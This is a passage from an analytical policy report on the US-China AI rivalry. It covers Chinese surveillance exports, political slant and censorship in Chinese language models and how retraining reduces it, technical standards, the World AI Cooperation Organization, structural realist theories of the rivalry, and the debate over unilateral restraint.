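The timing of purchases suggests that crime isn't the whole explanation. When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy rose by one standard deviation, its chance of buying surveillance AI from a Chinese company that year rose by seven to ten percentage points. This result is only borderline statistically significant, but Beraja and colleagues found no such rise in purchases of American surveillance AI or of other Chinese technology, and no rise in mature democracies. Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more Chinese weapons in years of unrest.

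Beraja and colleagues also found that, among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, those that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest later saw a larger decline in the quality of their elections, on an index covering fairness, media bias, violence and monitoring. Of the 21 countries that bought an above-median amount, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. With so few countries, chance alone would produce a difference this large nearly one time in five.

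The economists don't claim that the equipment caused the decline. A government that has decided to crack down will probably buy weapons and rig elections as well as buy cameras, and it might have done the first two without the cameras. Their earlier study found that facial recognition reduced unrest in China, which gives some reason to think the equipment helps. But China's police had huge databases and plenty of trained staff, which many buyers lack.

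### American, Israeli and European sellers

Western companies sell to repressive governments too. Purchases of American surveillance AI during unrest were associated with a decline in election quality about as large as that for Chinese purchases, though the estimate is less precise. The dataset includes an American company's sale to Kuwait, an Israeli company's sale to Brazil's federal police, who used the product against drug smugglers, and a sale by Germany's Bosch of security systems for the bridge linking Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao. It mostly leaves out phone-hacking software such as Pegasus, made by Israel's NSO Group, which governments have used against journalists and dissidents, so a fuller count of surveillance technology would make China look less exceptional.

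Of the 23 American companies in the dataset, only three had announced limits on such sales. IBM's limits depended on the type of regime, Microsoft wouldn't sell to police departments, and Google wouldn't sell to governments at all. These policies don't explain why China's customers are more autocratic, because American exports leaned further towards mature democracies before the first company adopted such a policy in 2018.

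An American lead in frontier models would do little to curb this trade. All of these sales took place before ChatGPT, and the cameras and matching software don't need a frontier model. Governments can buy them from dozens of countries, so plenty of sellers would remain even if the United States or China left the market entirely. Joint restrictions by the main exporters would be more likely to work, although China has little reason to join them.

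### Political slant in Chinese models

Chinese models carry political limits partly because Chinese law requires them. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Slovak research institute CEIAS, describes the test a company must pass before offering a chatbot to the public in China. The company submits 2,000 questions on sensitive subjects, and the model must handle at least 90% of them acceptably, by refusing or by staying within approved boundaries. The model may refuse no more than 5% of harmless questions. When the company publishes the model's weights, they retain some of the training used to meet these requirements.

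The best-known comparison with American models comes from CAISI, the US government's testing centre. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, reports that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives the underlying rates, which are less dramatic. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading Party claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, against 2 to 3% for the American models.

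Two months later, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with more questions. The model agreed with about 26% of Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI's later evaluation of DeepSeek V4 and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) report no tests of political narratives, and UK AISI and CAISI tested only the cyber skills of Kimi K3. Evidence on the newest models therefore comes from private testers and academics.

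In April 2026 CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan. The questions ranged from food to political opposition, and Claude graded how far material about China had displaced the answer. When Kimi K2.5 was asked how Australia viewed the international order, it soon moved on to China's commitment to peaceful development under the leadership of the Communist Party. The table covers the ten most sensitive topics and excludes Taiwan. It gives the share of answers in which China substantially displaced the subject.

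| Model | Questions in English | Questions in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

The models did this whether the country in question was friendly or hostile to China. They were much worse on Taiwan, and Qwen responded to a question about the island's food with a statement that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. The test has weaknesses. An AI system graded the answers, and the questions went through OpenRouter, which can send them to different hosts with their own settings. The test also measured only whether Chinese positions intruded, so a factually wrong answer could still get a perfect score.

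The limits on Chinese models seem to protect the Chinese government in particular. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on political requests that differed only in their setting, which was China, a foreign country or an invented place. Chinese models refused far more often when the setting was China. They also refused requests to help people organise more often than requests for political criticism, even for peaceful demonstrations in support of the government. Research has found that Chinese censors have the same priority, because collective action is more dangerous to the Party than complaints.

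A dictator outside China would therefore benefit less from these limits than one might expect. According to Liu and colleagues' results, a model that won't help plan a march in Beijing is considerably more likely to help plan one in his own capital. The CEIAS answers would hide some information about his country, but they would make poor propaganda for him because they are so obviously about China.

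Newer tests find large differences among Chinese models. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving harmless claims but only 18% of those involving claims critical of China, while ten of the 19 models tested had a gap of less than ten percentage points. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) put hundreds of questions to models from several countries and found that recent Chinese models other than DeepSeek rarely refuse political questions and often endorse official positions instead. But Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights.

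A model that endorses a position probably influences users more than one that refuses to answer, because a user who gets a refusal knows that something is missing. Slant is hardest to notice in routine work. Ozerov found that some models, including OpenAI's latest image model, complete ordinary tasks with wording that implies Taiwan is part of China. Most of the models he tested, including American ones, were also more favorable to China in Chinese than in English, although the difference was much larger in models made in China.

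### What retraining changes

Anyone with the weights of a Chinese model can try to remove its political limits. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes two methods people have used on DeepSeek's R1. One is to train the model further on factual answers to questions it used to avoid. The other is to find the parameters most closely linked to censorship and edit or remove them. Both reportedly cut refusals while leaving most of the model's other abilities intact.

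Companies also use Chinese models to train smaller ones of their own, and the evidence on whether the slant carries over is mixed. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that CTGT, a San Francisco company, trained a model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. DeepSeek's answers stated that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, but the new model's answers acknowledged the camps. The experiment covered only one pair of models, and CTGT couldn't establish why the censorship had disappeared. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Naseh and colleagues, which found that R1's censorship did pass to models distilled from it. Ozerov found that retrained versions of Qwen leaned less towards China, but that the original slant sometimes came back.

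Who runs the model also matters. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the answers of DeepSeek's R1 on Chinese subjects differed clearly from those of a group of mostly Western models, while the version hosted by Amazon showed no such difference. Yet CEIAS cites a study that found censorship in copies of R1 running on researchers' own machines, so the slant can't come only from filters on DeepSeek's servers.

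A company that cares about the slant can therefore probably remove most of it, but many users won't know it is there. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) reports more than 3 billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen. If even a small fraction of these are used in schools, newsrooms and government offices, many people could get a distorted picture of Taiwan or Xinjiang.

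That would be a real gain for Beijing, but spreading propaganda about China is different from turning other countries into dictatorships. A government that wanted a chatbot to censor its own critics would have to train one to do so, and it could start from either a Chinese or an American open-weight model.

An American lead would help only if it were in the models that people abroad choose. The best American models are mostly closed and expensive. The House Homeland Security Committee finds that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative at the price and performance users want, and its first recommendation is to build one. It also describes China's release of open weights as a deliberate strategy to make the world dependent on it. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, judge that the releases have more to do with commercial reasons than political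 ones, and report that leaders of Chinese laboratories said they faced no government pressure to close their weights. Both accounts could be true, since Beijing can support a practice that companies adopted to win customers. In either case, improving the best closed American model wouldn't provide a cheaper one to users abroad, such as a school in Kenya.

### Technical standards

A technical standard is an agreed way of doing something, such as storing a camera's images or testing a model in a laboratory. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies, including ZTE and Dahua, were proposing standards for facial recognition and video monitoring at the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency whose standards many poorer countries adopt as policy. A standard written around one company's products gives that company an advantage in later contracts.

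The effects of exporting technical standards are mostly commercial. A common video format makes it easier to connect cameras to a police database, but it doesn't determine whether police need a warrant to search that database. A government that wanted mass surveillance could also conduct it using a German standard.

AI safety standards could be more political. China's technical standard for chatbots treats violations of "core socialist values" as a safety risk, alongside discrimination and theft of intellectual property. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese regulators still see AI safety mainly as information control, and relay a sceptic's warning that cooperation on safety could legitimise that view. A country that copied China's chatbot standard would import censorship quite directly. This is a risk to watch for in negotiations, but there is little evidence so far that such standards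 have changed how any country governs.

Having the best model gives a country some influence, because others tend to build around popular products. But standards bodies decide through committees, where people who attend and write proposals have a large advantage. The United States could be a year ahead in AI and still lose a debate over camera standards if its companies didn't send anyone.

### The Action Plan and the World AI Cooperation Organization

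China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The plan's nonbinding proposals include helping poorer countries with computing and training, sharing more open-source technology, setting common standards and giving the United Nations a central role. The plan also calls for respect for national sovereignty, which in Chinese diplomacy includes each government's right to control information as it likes. That principle protects authoritarian governments from outside criticism, but it doesn't require democracies to become more authoritarian.

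At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international body, according to the Shanghai government's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). A year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. No major Western democracy joined. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

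Beijing presents WAICO as a way to give poorer countries access to AI. State broadcaster CGTN (2026) calls it a response to the Global South's wish to close the gap in digital technology and AI. Xi promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years, and cooperation centres with the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. This is a modest offer, since each country would get only about 36 training places a year even if they all went to the other 28 founders.

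Critics think Beijing wants to use WAICO to write the rules for AI. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, reports that observers see a deliberate attempt to create a parallel system under Chinese leadership, and that China is staffing the organisation from its own ministries. The UN had held its first global dialogue on AI governance in Geneva ten days before the WAICO signing. Critics think WAICO could set standards and make poorer countries dependent on China before the UN agrees on anything binding.

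Graylin and colleagues agree with the critics about Beijing's intent but with the defenders about what WAICO offers, which closely resembles the UN's own plans for training and affordable computing. That seems fair, since WAICO had not produced a substantive programme of work when they wrote and it was too early to judge it by its rules. Membership also isn't good evidence that a country has become more authoritarian. Belarus and Cuba were authoritarian long before they joined, and Brazil and Indonesia hold competitive elections.

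Countries that join for training and computing are unlikely to lose interest because an American model moves further ahead, but they might if someone made them a better offer. On the day of the signing, Secretary of State Marco Rubio instructed American diplomats by cable to promote American AI products and to describe building rival systems from scratch as a waste of resources, Hajdari reports. The cable was partly meant to counter arguments for "AI sovereignty" that were gaining ground in Europe, but such a sales pitch is unlikely to win over a poorer country that wants training and a say in the rules.

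### How much of the claim about global order has support

The claim that Chinese AI leadership would spread authoritarian governance is strongest for surveillance equipment. China sells it disproportionately to governments that are likely to misuse it, and they seem to buy more when their people protest. There is also good evidence that many Chinese open-weight models keep China's political limits when used abroad, though these limits mostly protect the Chinese government's image and users can often remove them. There is very little evidence that standards or WAICO have made any country more authoritarian.

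Staying seven months ahead in frontier models would not make much difference to any of the four channels. Cheap and open American models, American participation in standards bodies, and restrictions on surveillance exports would address the problem more directly. The United States could pursue all three without treating AI as a race, although someone who believes in the race could support them too.

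Future AI could change this. If Aschenbrenner is right that advanced systems could replace police and soldiers, a country that developed them first could choose which governments got them, and that choice would matter far more than any sale of cameras. The Chinese government already sells to repressive regimes and might well sell them these systems too. An American lead would then be valuable, provided that the US government refused to sell the systems to such regimes and kept the models from being stolen or copied. It would probably need to pass a law to prevent sales, since only three American surveillance companies had announced any limits on theirs.

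## The structural realist account of the rivalry

Arbel and Tokson fear that talk of an AI race will help create one. The fourth premise of the case for the race frame is that some causes of the rivalry would remain even if people stopped calling it a race. The most ambitious argument for this premise comes from *structural realists*, a school of international relations scholars. They think states compete, whatever their leaders believe or say, because no authority above them can guarantee their safety. If they are right, two peaceful governments that had never heard the phrase "AI race" would end up in much the same position as the United States and China.

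### From a world without police to a contest over AI

Kenneth Waltz set out structural realism in his 1979 book *Theory of International Politics*. He described the international system as *anarchic*, meaning that no government sits above states, not that the world is in chaos. John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, reduces Waltz's theory to two assumptions in *Reckless States and Realism*: states are the key actors in an anarchic system, and their main motive is to survive. Waltz deduced from these assumptions that states care a great deal about the balance of power and try to be somewhat stronger than their potential rivals. He compared them to firms in a market. A firm that ignores its costs may go bankrupt even if its managers care little about profit, and the surviving firms tend to copy whatever works.

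Mearsheimer went further in his 2001 book *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*. Wilson Center's *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*, an account of a talk he gave about the book, lists five assumptions: the international system is anarchic, every state has some ability to attack, no state can be certain of another's long-term intentions, survival is the highest goal, and states calculate rationally. He concludes that a great power should get as much power as it can, because nobody can know in advance how much will be enough. In a 2020 interview with the podcast Manifold, he called states "black boxes", meaning that his theory distinguishes great powers only by their size, not by whether they are democracies or dictatorships.

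The argument about AI takes five steps:

1. No court or police force can make the United States or China keep a promise to the other.
2. Each could do the other terrible harm, and neither can know what the other's leaders will want in ten years.
3. Each therefore relies on its own power, measured against the other's.
4. AI adds to military and economic power.
5. Each must therefore keep up in AI, because falling behind would put its safety in the other's hands.

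The structural realist argument is the same whatever anyone calls the contest. When Xi asks for global cooperation on AI, a structural realist in Washington doesn't need to know whether he means it, because Xi or his successor could change course. Beijing can reason the same way about American promises. In a conversation transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Mearsheimer points out that even if Russia's leaders trusted Trump, a hostile president may succeed him. Chinese leaders have the same problem with any assurance Trump gives them about chips.

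Structural realists accept that there is a security dilemma, but they think each side fears what the other can do, whatever either says about a race. A data centre that could train a better cyber weapon is alarming even if its owner says it will benefit humanity.

The two governments are acting alike on AI, which is some evidence for the black-box view. Chorzempa found their AI plans strikingly similar, and in 2026 each tried to keep its best models from foreigners. One would expect an elected government and a one-party state to do many of the same things if their position mattered more than their political systems. But governments also copy policies from countries that aren't their rivals, so the resemblance is only modest support.

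Mearsheimer has applied the theory to AI himself. In *John Mearsheimer says he hopes future China-US ties could prove him wrong* (Liu, Zhao and Yang, 2024), an interview with the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, he was asked whether AI could change great-power politics. He replied that it could change how states compete, as nuclear weapons did, but that as long as no higher authority stands above states, "AI doesn't matter". Waltz had similarly written that nuclear weapons changed how some states protect themselves but left the system anarchic. Bega (2023) uses the same theory but gives AI a larger role, as the means a state needs to gain "the hegemonic advantage".

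The weak point is the move from the fourth step to the fifth. AI is one source of power among several, so a state could in principle make up for weaker AI with more ships, factories or electricity. But *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026) argues that AI reshapes the sources of power themselves, which would leave a state with few ways to compensate. That may turn out to be true, though in the wars fought so far AI has been a useful addition to missiles and aircraft rather than a substitute for them.

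The five steps also don't mention AGI or specify how fast a government should go. Someone could accept every step and still not know whether to spend another $100 billion on data centres. In *Public intellectual and the prison of theory*, Karkour (2026) complains that Mearsheimer describes the limits within which states must act but gives policymakers little help in dealing with the consequences.

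### Relative gains

Two countries can both profit from a deal and one of them can still have a good reason to refuse it. Joseph Grieco gave the standard explanation in his 1988 article *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*. A partner that gains more today may be stronger tomorrow, and nothing stops it from using that strength. Grieco expressed the worry as a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

Here U is what the deal is worth to a state, V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much the state cares about falling behind.

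Suppose that a trade in AI technology would give the United States 4 and China 6. The deal is worth 4 − 2k to the United States, where k measures how much a state cares about its relative position. If k is 0, the United States cares only about its own gain, and the deal is worth 4. At k = 2 the deal is worth nothing, and above that the United States refuses it, even though accepting would make it richer. The deal is worth 6 + 2k to China, so the more China cares about its relative position, the more it likes the deal.

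Grieco thought that k, a state's sensitivity to gaps between its gains and its partner's, was above zero even between allies. It should be much higher between the United States and China, and higher for advanced chips than for soybeans, because chips can be used to train a model to hack power grids.

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, accepts most of Grieco's realism but finds faults in the formula. One is that a state using it would accept some very lopsided deals, which Grieco meant to show are hard to reach. If a state gains 25, its partner gains 60 and k is 0.7, the result is 25 − 24.5, or 0.5, so the state should accept even though its partner gains more than twice as much.

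Lieshout's more important objection is that Grieco leaves out what happens if there is no deal. Suppose that without an agreement the United States would lose 3 and China would lose 1, perhaps because of an AI accident that hurts both. The American result would be −3 − 2k, compared with 4 − 2k under the deal. The deal is better by 7 whatever the value of k. Structural realism is therefore compatible with two rivals who fear the same disaster signing an agreement that favours one of them.

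Duncan Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* shows that worries about relative gains obstruct cooperation between two states much more than among several. Grieco's argument therefore fits AI unusually well, since American and Chinese companies build nearly all the leading models.

But analysts can measure k only by watching what governments do, so one who explains a ban on chip sales by a high k, and a decision to allow them by a low k, has only redescribed the decisions.

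### Promises that neither side can guarantee

Mearsheimer's argument relies on uncertainty about intentions, but more openness between the two governments might not solve the problem, because two sides can understand each other's motives perfectly and still be unable to trust each other. James Fearon showed this in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which describes a *commitment problem*, in which both sides would prefer a settlement to a fight, but one of them will have a reason to break the settlement later and cannot commit now to keeping it.

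His model of preventive war fits AI well. Suppose the United States and China must divide something valuable every year, such as influence in the western Pacific. If having all of it is worth 1 this year, and each year counts for 90% as much as the year before, then having all of it permanently is worth 10. If China fought now, it would have an even chance of winning everything, which is worth 5, but the war would do it 2 worth of harm, so fighting is worth 3. From next year, however, a new AI system will raise America's chance of winning from 50% to 70%.

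Once the United States has the system, it can demand 90% of the influence each year, because China would rather accept the remaining 10% than fight at worse odds. The most the United States can offer for peace is all of the influence this year, worth 1 to China, and 10% of it in every later year, worth another 0.9. The total of 1.9 is less than the 3 China expects from fighting now, so China does better to fight. A permanent even split would give China 5 and spare both sides a war, but no American president can stop a later one from using the advantage. If the system raised America's chance of winning only to 55%, peace would be worth 3.25 to China, and it would accept.

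Fearon's general condition for a preventive attack is:

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

The rising state's chance of winning is p₁ now and p₂ later, δ is the weight of each year relative to the one before, and c is the harm war would do to the declining state. Fearon emphasizes that the declining state may fight even if it doesn't expect an attack, because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger.

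*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies this reasoning to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war before one state develops it. Nuclear weapons are a strong reason to doubt that the risk is significant. In the example, China would accept the bad peace if its losses from war exceeded 4, and its losses from a nuclear war would be far more than two-fifths of anything it could win. But a state that can't risk war can still take less dangerous steps for the same reason, such as sabotaging a data centre, cutting off the rival's chips or starting a crash programme. The commitment problem therefore explains rivalry short of war better than it explains war.

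Powell (2006) argues that the different commitment problems Fearon describes share one basic mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. If so, AI should cause the most trouble when it changes the balance of power quickly. A steady US lead of seven months, with gradual progress on both sides, gives China little reason to do anything drastic, but China would have more reason if the lead were visibly growing through recursive self-improvement.

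The problem also affects trade in anything that is a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons was that the Finns couldn't trust Stalin not to use the islands to press for more. The refusal led to a war that both countries had wanted to avoid. Advanced chips resemble those islands, since a country that buys them will be stronger in the next negotiation.

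However, Fearon finds that bargaining over territory leads to war only if the smallest piece that could change hands would greatly alter the odds of winning. Governments can allow chip sales in small batches or restrict them to older models, so the United States and China have room to trade without either giving away much at once.

### When the same structure favours restraint

Realists disagree about how much power a state should want. The National Interest's *The Best Defense* explains that *defensive realists* think states compete until they feel reasonably secure, while *offensive realists*, led by Mearsheimer, think states keep competing until they achieve something like dominance. Defensive realists accept that the world is anarchic, but they think a state that keeps grabbing power often makes itself less safe, because it frightens others into arming or allying against it.

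Robert Jervis argued in his 1978 article "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether a state can tell its neighbour's defensive weapons from offensive ones. If defence is easier and the difference is obvious, a state can protect itself without threatening anyone. Charles Glaser added in "Realists as Optimists", published in the mid-1990s, that restraint can be a form of self-help. A state that limits its offensive weapons does something an aggressor would be reluctant to do, which gives its rival some reason to believe it is peaceful.

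Fearon's model makes the point about defence more precise. The more a state gains by striking first, the fewer peaceful settlements will hold, because each side needs a better deal to forgo attacking first. If the gain exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war, no settlement will hold.

By this standard, the United States and China are fairly safe as long as each can retaliate after a nuclear attack. Neither has to match every advance in AI to survive, so a defensive realist in Washington could accept being a few months behind in many uses. Cyber operations are more worrying because attackers probably have the advantage for now, and an AI system that could find submarines would be worse still.

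Defence is much harder to tell from offence with AI. A model that finds software flaws so that engineers can fix them can find the same flaws for spies. Satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show what is running inside it. Glaser's signals are therefore harder to send with AI than with fortifications, which can't advance into a neighbour's territory.

Anarchy alone therefore doesn't force a state to keep up in AI. Whether it must keep up depends on what the technology does, and the answer may differ for cyber weapons and logistics software. Mearsheimer would tell a government to pursue an advantage wherever it could do so without sacrificing too much, while Jervis would tell it to ask first whether the advantage would make it safer.

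China-US Focus raises a harder problem for defensive realists, arguing that the competition in military AI is worse than a security dilemma because neither side is merely trying to preserve the status quo. In a security dilemma, both states would be content with what they have if they could be sure of each other's intentions. Reassurance is less effective when one state wants something the other is determined to deny it, and Taiwan and the United States are right to believe that China wants Taiwan.

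### Ideas, politics and Taiwan

Alexander Wendt's objection is more fundamental, because he doubts that anarchy determines whom states fear. In "Anarchy Is What States Make of It" (1992), he argues that states learn who is a friend and who is an enemy from their dealings with each other, so the same distribution of weapons can mean very different things to them. In his best-known example, 500 British nuclear weapons are less threatening to the United States than five North Korean ones.

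Some realists concede part of this. Reading notes from MIT Seminar XXI summarise Stephen Walt's view that states form alliances against threats rather than against power, and that perceived intentions help determine what counts as a threat. Britain in 1939 feared Nazi Germany but saw the United States, another great power, as a potential ally. Similarly, Washington isn't trying to cut Britain off from advanced chips, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Mearsheimer would answer that Britain is no longer a great power and depends on American protection. That would explain why Washington doesn't restrict Britain today, but not why Britain saw the United States as a potential ally in 1939.

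If Wendt is right, the language of a race could do harm by leading officials to see the other country as an enemy. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University makes this case about AI in *Beyond the AI Race*, arguing that the race story leads policymakers to read even precautionary measures as hostile, which makes cooperation look like giving up an advantage. *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, finds that arms-race framing shapes budgets, military planning and industrial policy.

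It is hard to tell how much of this the language causes, because race talk has become more common as China has become more powerful. The second Trump administration is a more informative case because its talk and policy diverged. It promised to win the race, then let Nvidia sell China better chips. If slogans drove policy, those sales would be very odd. Wendt could fairly reply that he is writing about beliefs that took decades to form, not slogans, but then dropping the word "race" wouldn't change much.

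Hawks don't need structural realism to argue that the rivalry would continue even if people stopped calling it a race. In "The Arms Race Is About Politics", published in the winter of 1972–73, the strategist Colin Gray argued that states build weapons against each other because they disagree about something, and that the weapons are mostly a symptom of the disagreement. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) extend this to AI in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They argue that the United States and China want fundamentally different world orders, that AI is a means of shaping that order, and that no invention can erase such differences.

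This argument is more modest than Mearsheimer's because it is about two particular governments rather than all great powers. It also has a more solid basis, since one can see that Beijing and Washington disagree about Taiwan without accepting a general theory of international politics. Dodge and Hochberg claim more than they can show when they state flatly that Beijing intends to cheat on any AI agreement, but the fourth premise doesn't need that claim. The dispute over the future of Taiwan's 23 million people will continue even if American officials start saying "adoption competition".

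The two accounts differ over what could end the rivalry. If Gray is right, a settlement over Taiwan or a Chinese government with different aims might end it. Mearsheimer would expect the competition to continue in either case, as long as China remained powerful.

History gives some support to both. In 1972 President Nixon made peace with Mao's China, whose government was much further from American ideals than today's, because both countries feared the Soviet Union. Mearsheimer cites this as an example of sound strategy, and it is hard to explain if ideology drives rivalry. But by his own theory, Russia and the United States should now be cooperating against China. In his 2026 article he calls the alignment between Moscow and Beijing an anomaly, according to a summary in the magazine India's World. He explains it by choices and beliefs inside states, which his theory treats as black boxes.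 He blames the expansion of NATO and, in the Singju Post conversation, a hatred of Russia among Western elites.

### What the theory rules out

If structural realism could explain whatever the two governments did, it would give the race frame no support. But Mearsheimer, at least, told Liu and colleagues that good relations with a peacefully rising China would prove him wrong, and that he hoped to see them.

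In 2001, while the United States was helping China's economy grow, Mearsheimer predicted that the two would become rivals once China was strong. Most people he spoke to thought this was foolish, but the prediction has held up. In *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, Mearsheimer (2026) looks ahead another 50 years. India's World reports that he dates China's arrival as a great power to about 2017 and thinks at least one major crisis with the United States is "likely, maybe even highly likely".

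The prediction deserves credit, but people who distrusted the Communist Party's ambitions made it too, so its success doesn't show that structure caused the rivalry. The years before 2017 also fit the theory poorly, because a state that worried about relative gains would hardly have spent a quarter of a century helping to build its next rival. Mearsheimer argues that the United States had no competitor at the time and was free to act on liberal ideas. He may well be right, but that means ideas can override concern for the balance of power for long enough to change the balance. Snyder (2002), in *Mearsheimer's World*, called the original book "a major theoretical advance" but criticized its neglect of domestic politics and institutions.

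American chip sales are a current test of structural realism. In the Singju Post conversation, Mearsheimer says that "security always trumps prosperity" when a state's survival is at risk. If AI will help decide which great power is stronger, the United States should not sell AI hardware to its main rival, and the Trump administration's decision on the H200 appears to violate that principle.

A structural realist could say that the H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip and that selling it doesn't endanger American survival. This is reasonable, but it implies that the race is less urgent than the politicians who talk about it suggest, because they treat small differences in compute as vital.

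Another defence is that the sales weaken China in the long run, since companies that buy from Nvidia have less reason to buy from Huawei and remain dependent on the United States. This relative-gains argument for selling may be correct, but if concern about relative gains can justify both the ban and the sale, it didn't predict which policy the United States would choose.

The remaining option is to call the decision a mistake, as Schumer did. Waltz can do this easily, because he never assumed that states always act sensibly, only that they suffer when they don't. It is harder for Mearsheimer, because his fifth assumption is that states calculate rationally. The simplest explanation of the sales involves factors he leaves out, such as a president who likes deals and a very valuable company that wanted a deal.

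China's side of the trade fits the theory better. Beijing's limits on buying foreign chips are almost exactly what Mearsheimer would expect of a great power that puts security ahead of prosperity.

Together, the two policies suggest that structural pressure is real but leaves governments room to choose. It helps explain why both governments treat chips as a security matter far more than they do cars, but it doesn't determine which chips the United States lets China buy in a given year. That also depends on who is president and who influences him.

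The summits of 2026, at which Trump and Xi discussed AI, are a much weaker test of structural realism. The United States and the Soviet Union set up hotlines and signed arms control treaties while remaining enemies, so talks between rivals are consistent with the theory. But Mearsheimer expects institutions that include every great power to weaken while the United States and China each build what he calls "bounded orders". The World AI Cooperation Organization, which has no major Western democracy among its founders, fits his description of a bounded order well.

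A joint statement or a new hotline would therefore be almost no evidence for or against his view. Strong evidence against it would be either country promising to give up a militarily useful form of AI and keeping that promise for years, even though it could have cheated undetected.

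## Whether rejecting the race frame is unilateral restraint

The fifth premise of the case for the race frame is that a side that stops competing will be exploited. If the rivalry would outlast any change of language, a country that relaxed while its rival kept working could suffer badly. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent making this argument in September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead.

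*Unilateral restraint* means slowing or limiting one's own AI development without a matching commitment from the rival. Hawks accuse people of advocating it when they want AI companies to slow down, and often when they only want politicians to stop talking about a race.

### Dodge and Hochberg's charge

Dodge and Hochberg make the strongest version of this charge. They oppose arms control for AI, which they think China wants for two reasons. The first is that China plans to cheat. They expect that American companies would mostly obey a treaty because the law would require it, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese labs ignored it. The second is that China is behind in models and hardware, so anything that slows the United States helps China catch up.

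They also think inspectors couldn't catch the cheating. An inspector can count missiles, but the same AI model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any visible change. This is the hardest part of the argument to answer, though Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section that contains it, according to a note at the end of the article.

Applied to the race frame, the charge has four steps:

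1. Dropping the frame slows the United States.
2. China does not slow down.
3. The gap closes.
4. China uses the result against the United States.

### A frame is not a policy

A government can stop talking about a race and still fund data centres, guard its labs' secrets and refuse to sell chips. Arbel and Tokson, for example, reject the race frame but want to protect the American lead. A government committed to winning the race can also hold its own companies back, as the Trump administration did in the summer of 2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. According to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*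 (2026), the administration exempted Chinese open-weight models from its framework for reviewing new models. The measures restricted releases rather than research, but they applied only to the American side.

Critics level the charge of unilateral restraint more often at safety rules than at vocabulary. The blogger Scott Alexander tried to estimate the cost of these rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. The main American bills required large AI companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. People at AI labs told him that complying might add 1% to the cost of training a model. He allowed another 1% for later demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. If the United States could train a model ten times bigger than China's best without the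 rules, it could train one about 9.8 times bigger with them.

Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. If each doubling of compute adds the same amount of time to the lead, the rules would shorten the American lead by three to six days. Chip sales could shorten it far more. He cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that one proposal then under discussion would cut the American advantage in new compute to about twofold, which by the same conversion is a lead of only four to seven months.

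These figures are rough, and they assume that the rules impose little burden. A law that required three months of testing before release would delay every new model by three months. Alexander also accepts that some rules could do real damage, such as a Colorado law that requires schools, hospitals and businesses to assess their AI systems for discrimination every year. Rules like that burden the users of AI, and China may already be ahead in adoption.

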